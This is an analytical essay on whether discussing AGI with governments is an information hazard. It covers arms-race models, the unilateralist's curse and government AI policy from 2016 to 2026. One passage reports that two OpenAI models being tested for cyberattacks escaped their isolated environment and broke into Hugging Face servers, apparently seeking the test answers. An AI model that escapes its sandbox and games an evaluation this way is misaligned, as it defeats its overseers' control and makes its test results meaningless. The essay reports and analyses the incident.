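In a December 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik wrote that a friend had objected to discussing the idea of an AI arms race. If the idea became widely known, the friend said, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave less time to work on making AI safe. Tomasik, who last revised the essay in 2016, told readers to take this "information-hazard concern seriously and remember the unilateralist's curse", using two terms that came from Bostrom's institute.

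He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had talked with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, about a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They agreed that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because this would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Their view is weak but interesting evidence that governments would rather race to build AI than regulate it. Chalmers was also being very indiscreet by explaining the idea to future army officers.

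Tomasik himself thought that talking about arms races was probably not very risky. He doubted that anyone could contain an idea already familiar from popular films. He argued that governments would need to understand the technology before they could agree on restrictions or ways to verify them, and that if they thought about it decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate before any of them fell far behind. He also pointed out that analysts of other military arms races seldom worry about discussing them in public, though he admitted that nobody hears from those who do. He thought a race between governments might even be better than what he called a Wild West race among a dozen private developers, since governments could impose a moratorium on private work. If discretion proved necessary, he suggested, people could promote international cooperation without saying why.

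When Tomasik posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI, a reader quoted his own warning about publicity. Tomasik replied that a forum post was hardly a concerted effort to reach government circles. He added that he had discussed whether to post it in two private conversations, where the general view was that sharing it there would do more good than harm. He was not sure that telling governments would be bad, but he wanted "careful consensus" before anyone tried it.

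Tomasik had only two conversations about the information before releasing it, but most of the biologists in the previous decade's disputes had not consulted anyone. The exchange also produced a distinction between writing for people already interested in AGI and trying to interest officials in it, which helps explain much of the behaviour that followed.

### Private documents and public lectures

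A LessWrong contributor reported hearing that people working on AGI policy later had a fair amount of private discussion, partly because ideas take time to reach a publishable form and partly because the participants worried about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse.

The contributor later saw a sample of the documents and found a problem that had little to do with governments. The policy researchers seemed to assume that a developer could make AGI both safe and competitive at a reasonable cost, so the main task was to stop developers from skimping on safety. Technical researchers were by then suggesting that no feasible amount of spending might be enough, and that the world might have to slow or stop AI development. Another reader said this matched his own impression of policy researchers, with Bostrom as an exception. The sample was small, but if it was typical, two groups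 with the same worry had planned for different problems without noticing, because the documents were private. Secrecy about the supposed new botulinum toxin did similar harm.

The clearest account of discretion towards governments comes from a contributor to an effective-altruist forum, who recalled in 2023 being "slightly against talking to governments about AGI" before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The writer had feared that governments would respond by investing in the technology and bring AGI closer. After seeing the world's reaction to ChatGPT and the race it started among companies, the writer thought that talking to governments was one of the best options left. This is one person's memory of a mild opinion. In a 2022 essay, Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace also advised against publicising AGI risk if AGI was near. The two sources show that some people favoured discretion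 about AGI, but not how many.

A belief in discretion leaves little evidence behind, because those who hold it most firmly have a reason not to write it down.

Meanwhile, several of the best-known people in the field were speaking quite openly. In 2011, Shulman published an abstract on AI arms races and arms control on a public blog. He pointed out that more computing power would let AI systems work faster than people could supervise them, an advantage a military might want. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, describes a recommended grant of $1.5 million for a research centre that would develop AI policies "to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others". Dafoe, a political scientist, told a conference in Boston in 2017 that superhuman AI in strategically important areas was likely within several decades and would transform international politics. In *Public Policy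 and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) set out what governments should aim for if machines came to surpass people.

These people can't have believed that governments must never learn about AGI, but some may have preferred that governments learn about it slowly, from careful people, and through papers few ministers would read.

### Explicit appeals to biology

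People who worried about information hazards in AI sometimes appealed to biosecurity, though usually for a different purpose. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) began with an imaginary group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference. The paper also recommended following existing conventions that discourage people from acting alone. Its example was a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous content after the publication of two studies that some people thought could help weapons developers. This appeals directly to how biologists handle information, but it supports a general rule about acting alone, not a claim about AGI and governments.

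The borrowing also went the other way. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish wrote a guide to discussing biological risks and asked readers to be familiar with Bostrom's typology and the unilateralist's curse before starting it. By then the two fields shared a vocabulary, so people trained in one could easily follow arguments in the other.

Tomasik's essay mentions biological weapons only as one of several technologies that countries have successfully banned, an example that supports arms control rather than silence. His examples of governments racing successfully are the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the American military network that preceded the internet. There is no sign that he or his friend was thinking of al-Qaeda or the Geneva Protocol.

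The claim that reasoning about bioterrorism led to silence about AGI is an inference from shared people and terms. It is reasonable, since Bostrom's typology contained both the biological example and the general concept that others applied to AI. But anyone who knew how the atomic bomb began could have decided on silence about AGI without considering biosecurity.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong and colleagues gave the case for ignorance some mathematical support, and called their result an information hazard. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster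 with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, a weak team can rarely make up for its lack of skill by being careless, but if *µ* is 0.5, it always can.

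The model has three versions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows everyone's.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team has an even chance of winning if neither knows anything about capabilities. If a completely safe team cut its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point. But it would also add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore stay completely safe, and there is no risk of disaster.

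If each team knows its own capability, the formula gives it a safety level of half that number. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75. The more capable team always wins, and with two teams the winner's capability averages 4/3. The winner's safety level therefore averages 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. The weaker team drops all its precautions and scores 1.3, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2 without falling behind, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the weaker team had a capability of only 0.3, the leader could be completely safe and still win. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

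So in this case, more knowledge means more danger at each step. But the order depends on the numbers:

| Two teams | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. As *µ* grows, dangerous winners become rare faster under private knowledge than under public knowledge. Under private knowledge, only weak teams take large risks, so a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak. Under public knowledge, danger requires only that the top two teams be close together. Armstrong and colleagues noted the exception in the last row, and suggested encouraging teams to share what they know in some situations and keep it secret in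 others. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

Every team in the model knows that there is a race and what the prize is worth, and has already entered. The three versions differ only in what the teams know about capabilities. Discretion about AGI is meant to stop governments from entering at all, so the model is not a direct argument for keeping them uninformed.

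The number of teams is more relevant to that. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when nobody knows anything, and to about 67% in the other two versions. This result should worry people if telling governments about AGI brings three more of them into the race. (With private knowledge and a high enough *µ*, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.) But the model does not predict whether a warning would bring governments in, or whether a government might enter to merge or regulate the existing teams, which would lower *n*.

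Later papers have continued to use the model as a starting point. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reused it with firms as the competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it and argues that officials who found it unacceptable to fall behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### What changes when luck matters

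In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. In a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager considered this assumption extreme because real research involves luck. They also objected to the assumption that only the winner could cause a disaster, since a loser's AI might do a great deal of harm too.

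They published the finished work as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). It has two states, and if one leads the other by a score of *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. Armstrong's model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

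A state that learns its rival's capability may discover that it is far ahead or far behind and has little to gain by cutting corners. Or it may discover that the two are close, and drop its precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only in decisive races. In an example they plot with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. As luck becomes more important, a leader with a close rival soon sees that sacrificing safety no longer helps much, whereas a state that doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts more slowly. Complete ignorance is still never more dangerous than private knowledge, but it is hard to bring about because a state usually has some idea of its own ability.

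Matters are worse in all three versions if the loser can also cause disasters. Each state is then only partly responsible for safety and leaves some of the work to the other, as countries do with carbon emissions. In the version with no knowledge and maximum enmity, safety can fall by half if the loser matters as much as the winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical examples, some of which count against secrecy. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans could not check this and believed they were far behind, so they built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would probably have slowed both projects.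 Other examples favor secrecy. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, publicly showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried to catch up. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret without provoking a similar response.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose each one to fit a particular combination of knowledge and lead. The article also wrongly describes South Africa's simple fission bombs as thermonuclear weapons. Khrushchev's boast was false, so it illustrates the danger of exaggeration more than the danger of true information.

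*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) cites this result when warning that if developers share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, a competitor might learn that it is behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Other models support more sharing. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leading competitor can sometimes avert a race by sharing some discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue a more dangerous technology. In newer models, competitors can also observe each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can see a company's internal AI only after a delay, which is more realistic than assuming that they know everything or nothing.

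### Ten discreet people

Anyone arguing for silence also has to account for the people who might speak anyway. Suppose that telling a government about AGI would do more harm than good, and that ten people could do so. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that speaking would help. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one speaks.

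*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the general formula. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a hundred people and the same 5% chance of error each, the chance of at least one mistake is over 99%. To bring that chance down to 5% for ten people, each would need to be wrong only about one time in 200.

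The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten had read the same essays and talked to the same friends, they might all be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone speaks could be as low as 5%. Tight-knit communities are therefore better at keeping quiet than the formula suggests, but they are also less likely to notice if silence is the mistake.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests. A person might ask whether speaking would still look like a good idea if everyone else who could speak had decided against it. In one example, the value of an action typically varies by about 1 on either side of zero, and people's estimates are off by a similar amount. Each member of a group of two should then act only if they estimate the value above 0.54, and each member of a group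 of four only if they estimate it above 1. The group could also let one member decide for everyone. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledged that this rule was unlikely to catch on.

The most natural remedy is to talk it over, as Tomasik did, but this is awkward when the dispute is over whether to share information, because consulting everyone who might reveal a secret means telling them the secret.

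The 2016 paper has a historical example that fits AGI much better than the imaginary HIV. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb. He vowed to tell nobody, but told his colleagues when war broke out because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. The paper says that this triggered the British atomic project. That gives him too much credit, since historians usually trace the project to a 1940 memorandum by two other refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. The correction strengthens the point about numbers, because Frisch and Peierls would still have written their memorandum if Rotblat had kept his vow.

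*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that people who act alone have often been right. It quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that it is "not at all clear" that a general rule of conformity would have improved history. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that pressure to conform is already strong, and that people who favour inaction should point to specific harms rather than a general rule. This is a good objection to citing the curse against every unpopular idea. But the essay makes an exception for fields that need particular caution, such as sharing weapons technology, and advice to a government about AGI may well fall under that exception.

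The formula also assumes, rather than shows, that speaking is harmful, and gives the probability that someone will speak anyway. If speaking would do good, it is fortunate that only one person in a group of ten needs to recognize this. Bostrom and his co-authors add that the problem reverses when any one member can block something good. A treaty to restrain AGI could fail because one necessary state refused to ratify it, so the curse makes both silence and regulation harder to achieve.

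For a person deciding whether to brief a minister about AGI, the unilateralist's curse is a reason to hesitate, because someone who disagrees with nine sensible colleagues may well be the one who is wrong. But as more people understand AGI, the curse also becomes a reason to expect that somebody else will brief the minister anyway.

### Publishing AI research and telling governments about AGI

A laboratory that withholds its code is guarding against what Bostrom called a data hazard. An adviser who avoids telling a minister that AGI could decide a war is guarding against a different kind, an attention hazard. A company could easily publish none of its methods and still brief ministers every week.

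In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness. He thought that publishing code and scientific findings would have mostly good effects in the near term. He worried about the last stage before superintelligence, when openness would leave the leading developers closer together. Suppose a developer needs six extra months to make a finished system safe. It can take them if it has a two-year lead, but probably not if twenty rivals are a month behind, and at least one of those rivals may be willing to go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

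He clearly favoured openness about safety techniques and generally favoured openness about a project's goals. Openness about capabilities, meaning what AI can do now and what developers expect next, is most relevant to discretion towards governments. He thought it would help society prepare, but might intensify a race and would make it easier for a government to see when and where to take over a leading project. Publishing the code, by contrast, might make a takeover less likely, since the government would have less to seize that others didn't already have. Because openness about capabilities has both benefits and risks, some people might prefer to tell only selected audiences. He mentioned technocrats who thought Europe's public arguments over genetically modified crops had obstructed a useful technology, and supporters of direct democracy who would reply that AI is too important to leave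 to insiders.

Bostrom thought it would probably be good, on balance, for many kinds of people to have more foresight about AI. Anyone who cites his typology to argue for keeping governments ignorant should also mention that he tentatively leaned the other way in this paper.

AI researchers disagreed about this at the time. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that even people who worked on AI safety disagreed, and that many of them feared secrecy would leave control of AGI in a few hands. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, had defended openness by arguing that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

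OpenAI soon became more cautious. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This staged release let outsiders look for problems before the most capable version was available. Withholding the full model guarded against a data hazard, but it also made GPT-2 famous, because newspapers could report that a company had built an AI too dangerous to release. Margaret Thatcher's government had similarly drawn attention to *Spycatcher* by trying to ban it.

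Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that people debating such decisions had taken many of their ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders because a company can then fix it. They warned that this might not hold for AI, since nobody can issue a patch that protects the public from convincing fake text, and advised AI researchers to consider a wider range of fields. The debate therefore drew on computer security before it drew on biology.

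Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues later reviewed biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology together in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They recommended that each AI laboratory have a board that reviews catastrophic risks, and that laboratories complete a questionnaire about those risks before publishing. They also proposed that researchers store sensitive findings in private repositories with a time stamp so that they could later prove who had discovered what, which is nearly what Victor Weisskopf had offered Frédéric Joliot in 1939. Their strongest argument for caution was that publication is irreversible, while a laboratory can still publish withheld work later. That argument is weaker for advice to governments, because delaying a warning until it is too late to affect policy is also irreversible.

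Wasil and colleagues hoped that such policies would reduce hype about AI as well as misuse. Here limits on publication overlap with discretion towards governments, because a striking paper may interest an official who would never read the technical parts. But a striking product may interest officials too. OpenAI released ChatGPT without a research paper or much technical detail, and ministers could try it like anyone else with an internet connection.

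## What drew governments' attention to AGI, 2016 to 2026

The argument for discretion assumes that governments become interested in AGI when somebody tells them how much it matters. Between 2016 and 2026, many governments became interested, first in AI generally and later in AGI, and officials often explained why. Their explanations make it possible to check how often a warning prompted this interest, and how often the cause was something discretion could not have hidden, such as a product anyone could use.

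Governments' explanations for their interest in AGI are not always candid. A minister has reason to mention a rival country when seeking a research budget, and worried scientists when seeking new rules. Dates help to check these explanations, because a policy that came before a warning cannot be a response to it.

### A board game in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. DeepMind's founders openly wanted to build AGI, but AlphaGo could only play Go, and nobody meant the match as a warning.

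Lee is South Korean, and he lost to AlphaGo in Seoul. Within days, his government promised a trillion won (about $860 million) for AI research over five years. *Nature* reported that President Park Geun-hye thought the country was lucky to have had its "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

China took longer to respond. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, cites two professors who had advised on the country's national AI plan. They called the AlphaGo match a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy at once. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose more after the match than at any other time that year. In April 2016 military thinkers held a workshop on what the match implied for command decisions. Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, quotes a later publication from the Chinese military's joint operations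 command centre, which argued that AlphaGo had demonstrated AI's "enormous potential" in combat command.

When AlphaGo played Ke Jie, China's best Go player, in May 2017, the Chinese government banned news outlets from covering the match. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year.

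Ding warns against treating either the national plan or AlphaGo as the beginning of China's AI policy. A five-year plan from 2016 had already put AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared. The state had been picking technologies and funding them as "megaprojects" since 2006. Ding considers economic benefit the main immediate motive. AlphaGo probably sped up a policy that officials were already making. People remember it, as they remember William Cohen's bag of sugar, because it makes a better story than a planning document.

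### What Chinese officials read

Chinese officials were also following American policy. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy to keep its military superiority through new technology, and the Chinese military responded by investing more in AI. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI. Baidu searches jumped again, and analysts later noticed similarities between the reports and China's plan. Ding finds it reasonable to think the reports partly inspired the plan, though he adds that Americans tend to assume others see events as they do.

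Allen, an American defence analyst who made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, found that government organisations there routinely translated, circulated and analysed American official and think-tank reports on AI. The officials he met had detailed, current knowledge of what Americans were doing. Published reports that explained AGI to the American government therefore informed the Chinese government too.

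One of the 2016 reports, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, did describe the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it advised that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Barack Obama told *Wired* that he had advised his national security team to worry less, for the time being, about machines taking over the world than about hostile hackers. The Chinese plan that followed was mainly about research, talent and industrial output. Its drafters seem to have taken from the Americans an example of how a government supports AI, which is closer to Bostrom's template hazard than to an attention hazard.

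The Chinese plan soon influenced American thinking in turn. Axios (2017) compared it with the Obama white paper of nine months earlier and reported that China apparently intended to spend much more. A Council on Foreign Relations article called for a surge of American attention and money like the one that followed Sputnik. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of China's military AI, cites his remark and the American and Chinese plans as signs of growing competition. Congress set up a national security commission on AI in 2018, and in 2021 the commission concluded that America was unprepared to compete. Each side had learned about the other's ambitions from documents published to promote AI, not to warn against it.

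Chinese officials voiced worries about an arms race mostly after the plan. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told a conference that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". A scholar at a military think tank told Allen privately that he favoured something like arms control, but he thought it would not be simple because AI was too cheap, too easy to spread and too hard to monitor. Meanwhile the defence ministry had set up two research organisations for AI and unmanned systems, each with more than 100 researchers. China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. He did not conclude that the officials were insincere, since governments have often condemned arms races while taking part in them.

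### Why hardly anyone minded

In December 2021, Ozzie Gooen pointed out on a forum for effective altruists that several companies were openly trying to build AGI and that officials treated them like any other exciting technology firm (Gooen 2021, *Why don't governments seem to mind*). By contrast, he expected that somebody would investigate a company that announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal.

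Officials had public warning about AGI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both talked publicly about the danger. OpenAI had published its plan to build AGI in 2018, and Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in the company the following year. Gooen listed signs of government interest that he would have expected to see, such as intelligence officers asking questions at AGI conferences or agencies publishing detailed scenarios, but he had no evidence of any.

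For seven years, famous people had said loudly that AGI could be both powerful and dangerous, and governments had neither raced to build it nor regulated it. Hearing this was evidently not enough to interest them, which is awkward for the argument for discretion.

One person who replied to Gooen thought that officials put AGI in the same category as Mars colonies, cryptocurrencies that would replace money, and fusion power, which companies had promised but few governments were planning around. Another, Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, thought transformative AI was still decades away and that governments would pay more attention as it got closer, as they had with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. David Manheim replied that a government is not a single actor. The Pentagon cannot publicly interfere with domestic business, and the FBI can only enforce existing laws. If officials had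 reliable news that aliens would arrive in ten years, he expected them to respond "by fighting about it and commissioning studies".

Manheim also pointed out that outsiders cannot see what agencies do in private, so some agencies may have been more interested than they looked. Britain was a public exception. Its *National AI Strategy*, published three months before Gooen's post, stated that the government took the long-term risk of AGI seriously. Warnings probably prompted that statement, since many of the people giving them worked in Oxford and Cambridge, but it had little visible effect for the next eighteen months.

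Gooen suspected that governments' lack of interest could end quickly, especially in the United States. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months later.

### A chatbot, then a one-sentence warning

The United States had already started trying to slow China down. On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing their military uses. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said in September that America needed to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The export controls were perhaps the most important competitive measure of the decade, and they were not a response to ChatGPT or to the warnings that followed it.

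ChatGPT prompted a rush of regulation. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked it in March 2023. In April, Chinese regulators published draft rules for such systems, and the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance both to developing "artificial general intelligence" and to preventing its risks, though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of general models to a bill under discussion since 2021. Three years later, Zhang Xiaoru (2026) still put ChatGPT first in a list of new challenges in *The World Urgently Needs to Improve AI Governance*, a survey for the state news agency Xinhua.

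On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded publicly that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. About a week later he announced an international summit, and he quoted the statement in a speech just before the summit took place. It was held at Bletchley Park in November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged there that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also founded an institute to test new models.

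This is the clearest case of a warning influencing a government, and it led Britain mainly towards testing and diplomacy. But the warning was not the only cause. ChatGPT had already made the subject urgent, and Sunak had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before the statement. He also promised a great deal of money for supercomputers and said he would not rush to regulate.

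In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself, and that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given him more to worry about. It would be hard to design a policy of discretion that covered popular films. The same month, the administration tightened its chip controls. A few weeks earlier, O'Shaughnessy (2023) had argued in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that talk of superintelligence might distort policy.

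### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence might soon follow. He warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, but also wrote that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the American government would end up running the project to build it. The essays would deeply worry a supporter of discretion. Ivanka Trump recommended them to her followers that September.

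In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that Americans had to take it seriously, although critics noted that the commission gave little evidence of this. Aschenbrenner's essays had made the same proposal respectable five months earlier and may well have influenced the recommendation. But the commission's job is to assess risks from China, so it probably needed little persuading.

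*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) then cited the recommendation as evidence of "growing calls" for deeper government involvement, and argued that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. This was also a warning, but about security, and its natural remedy was a larger role for the state.

In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI, much as Manheim would have predicted, but it did not create a programme to build AGI. Donald Trump had launched the Genesis Mission the month before to speed up science with AI. He compared it in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was not to build AGI.

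### DeepSeek and a proposal for deterrence

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best on many tests and cost much less to use. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, which he said needed to concentrate on competing. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices.

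But Trump had already chosen his policy. He had revoked Biden's order on 20 January and, the next day, hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private venture to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres. DeepSeek gave him another reason to keep to that policy. In July his administration published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to give governments the rest of the argument. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because they expected China to notice and sabotage it, and they thought the threat of sabotage could deter any country from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. They were unusually well placed to be heard, since Schmidt had chaired the national security commission on AI and Wang ran a company that supplied the Pentagon. No government publicly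 adopted the plan. The July action plan did call for testing advanced models for national security risks, but many others had recommended that too.

Companies' statements also drew attention. In 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba publicly adopted AGI and superintelligence as goals. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a summary of an NBC News report, describes this as a challenge to the common American view that China cared only about practical applications. No particular American policy can be traced to Alibaba's announcement.

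In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Sullivan, by then out of office, called the decision "nuts". A Brookings article defended it, arguing that critics assumed superintelligence was near when progress had in fact levelled off. That judgement looks wrong in hindsight, but the article was right that the two sides disagreed about how near superintelligence was. By this time Trump had heard from many people that AI would decide the contest with China, and he still preferred to sell the chips.

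### Mythos and the runaway agents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. The company judged it too dangerous for general release. It also started Project Glasswing, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes as an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis.

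Mythos was both a product and a warning, as GPT-2 had been in 2019. Governments had hardly reacted to GPT-2, which wrote plausible text. Mythos could do something that their own security agencies had done for decades, so officials could see why it mattered without a theory of superintelligence. Zhang reported that Mythos alarmed people in finance and technology.

In June 2026 the US government issued an executive order on pre-release access to AI models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* lists it as the closest thing the United States had to a verification system. Mythos is the most likely cause, because the order came two months after it and before the public heard about any serious escape by an AI agent, though the timing doesn't prove it.

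Governments can use early access to AI models for regulation or competition. Officials who test whether a model can break into their own country's power stations will also learn whether it can break into an enemy's. The Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies. *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese essay by Zhou Li (2026), describes Washington as tightening state control over AI for national security. It mentions a proposal, promoted by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for leading AI companies to transfer about 5% of their shares to a vehicle of the government's choosing. Policies that an American might call oversight looked to Zhou more like mobilisation, just as defensive work on germs had looked to the neighbours of France and Germany in the 1920s.

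In July came an accident. OpenAI had been testing two models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet, and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Within days Zhong Yan (2026) wrote about it on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*

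Zhong compared the models to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk. The article explained Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, made in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. It also reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. So the accident prompted the article, which drew on years of Western warnings to explain why the accident mattered. Zhong concluded that AI must stay under human control and that the American preference for leaving safety to the market had helped cause the trouble.

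### Trump and "super intelligence"

In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, again called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails. President Trump replied that the concerns were a hoax and that a president with a high IQ was the only guardrail needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

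A week later Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a new era. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord. *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes *Politico*'s explanation that Trump was trying to rebrand the technology amid calls to restrain it. If so, the warnings affected policy, but by leading an already enthusiastic president to promote AI harder.

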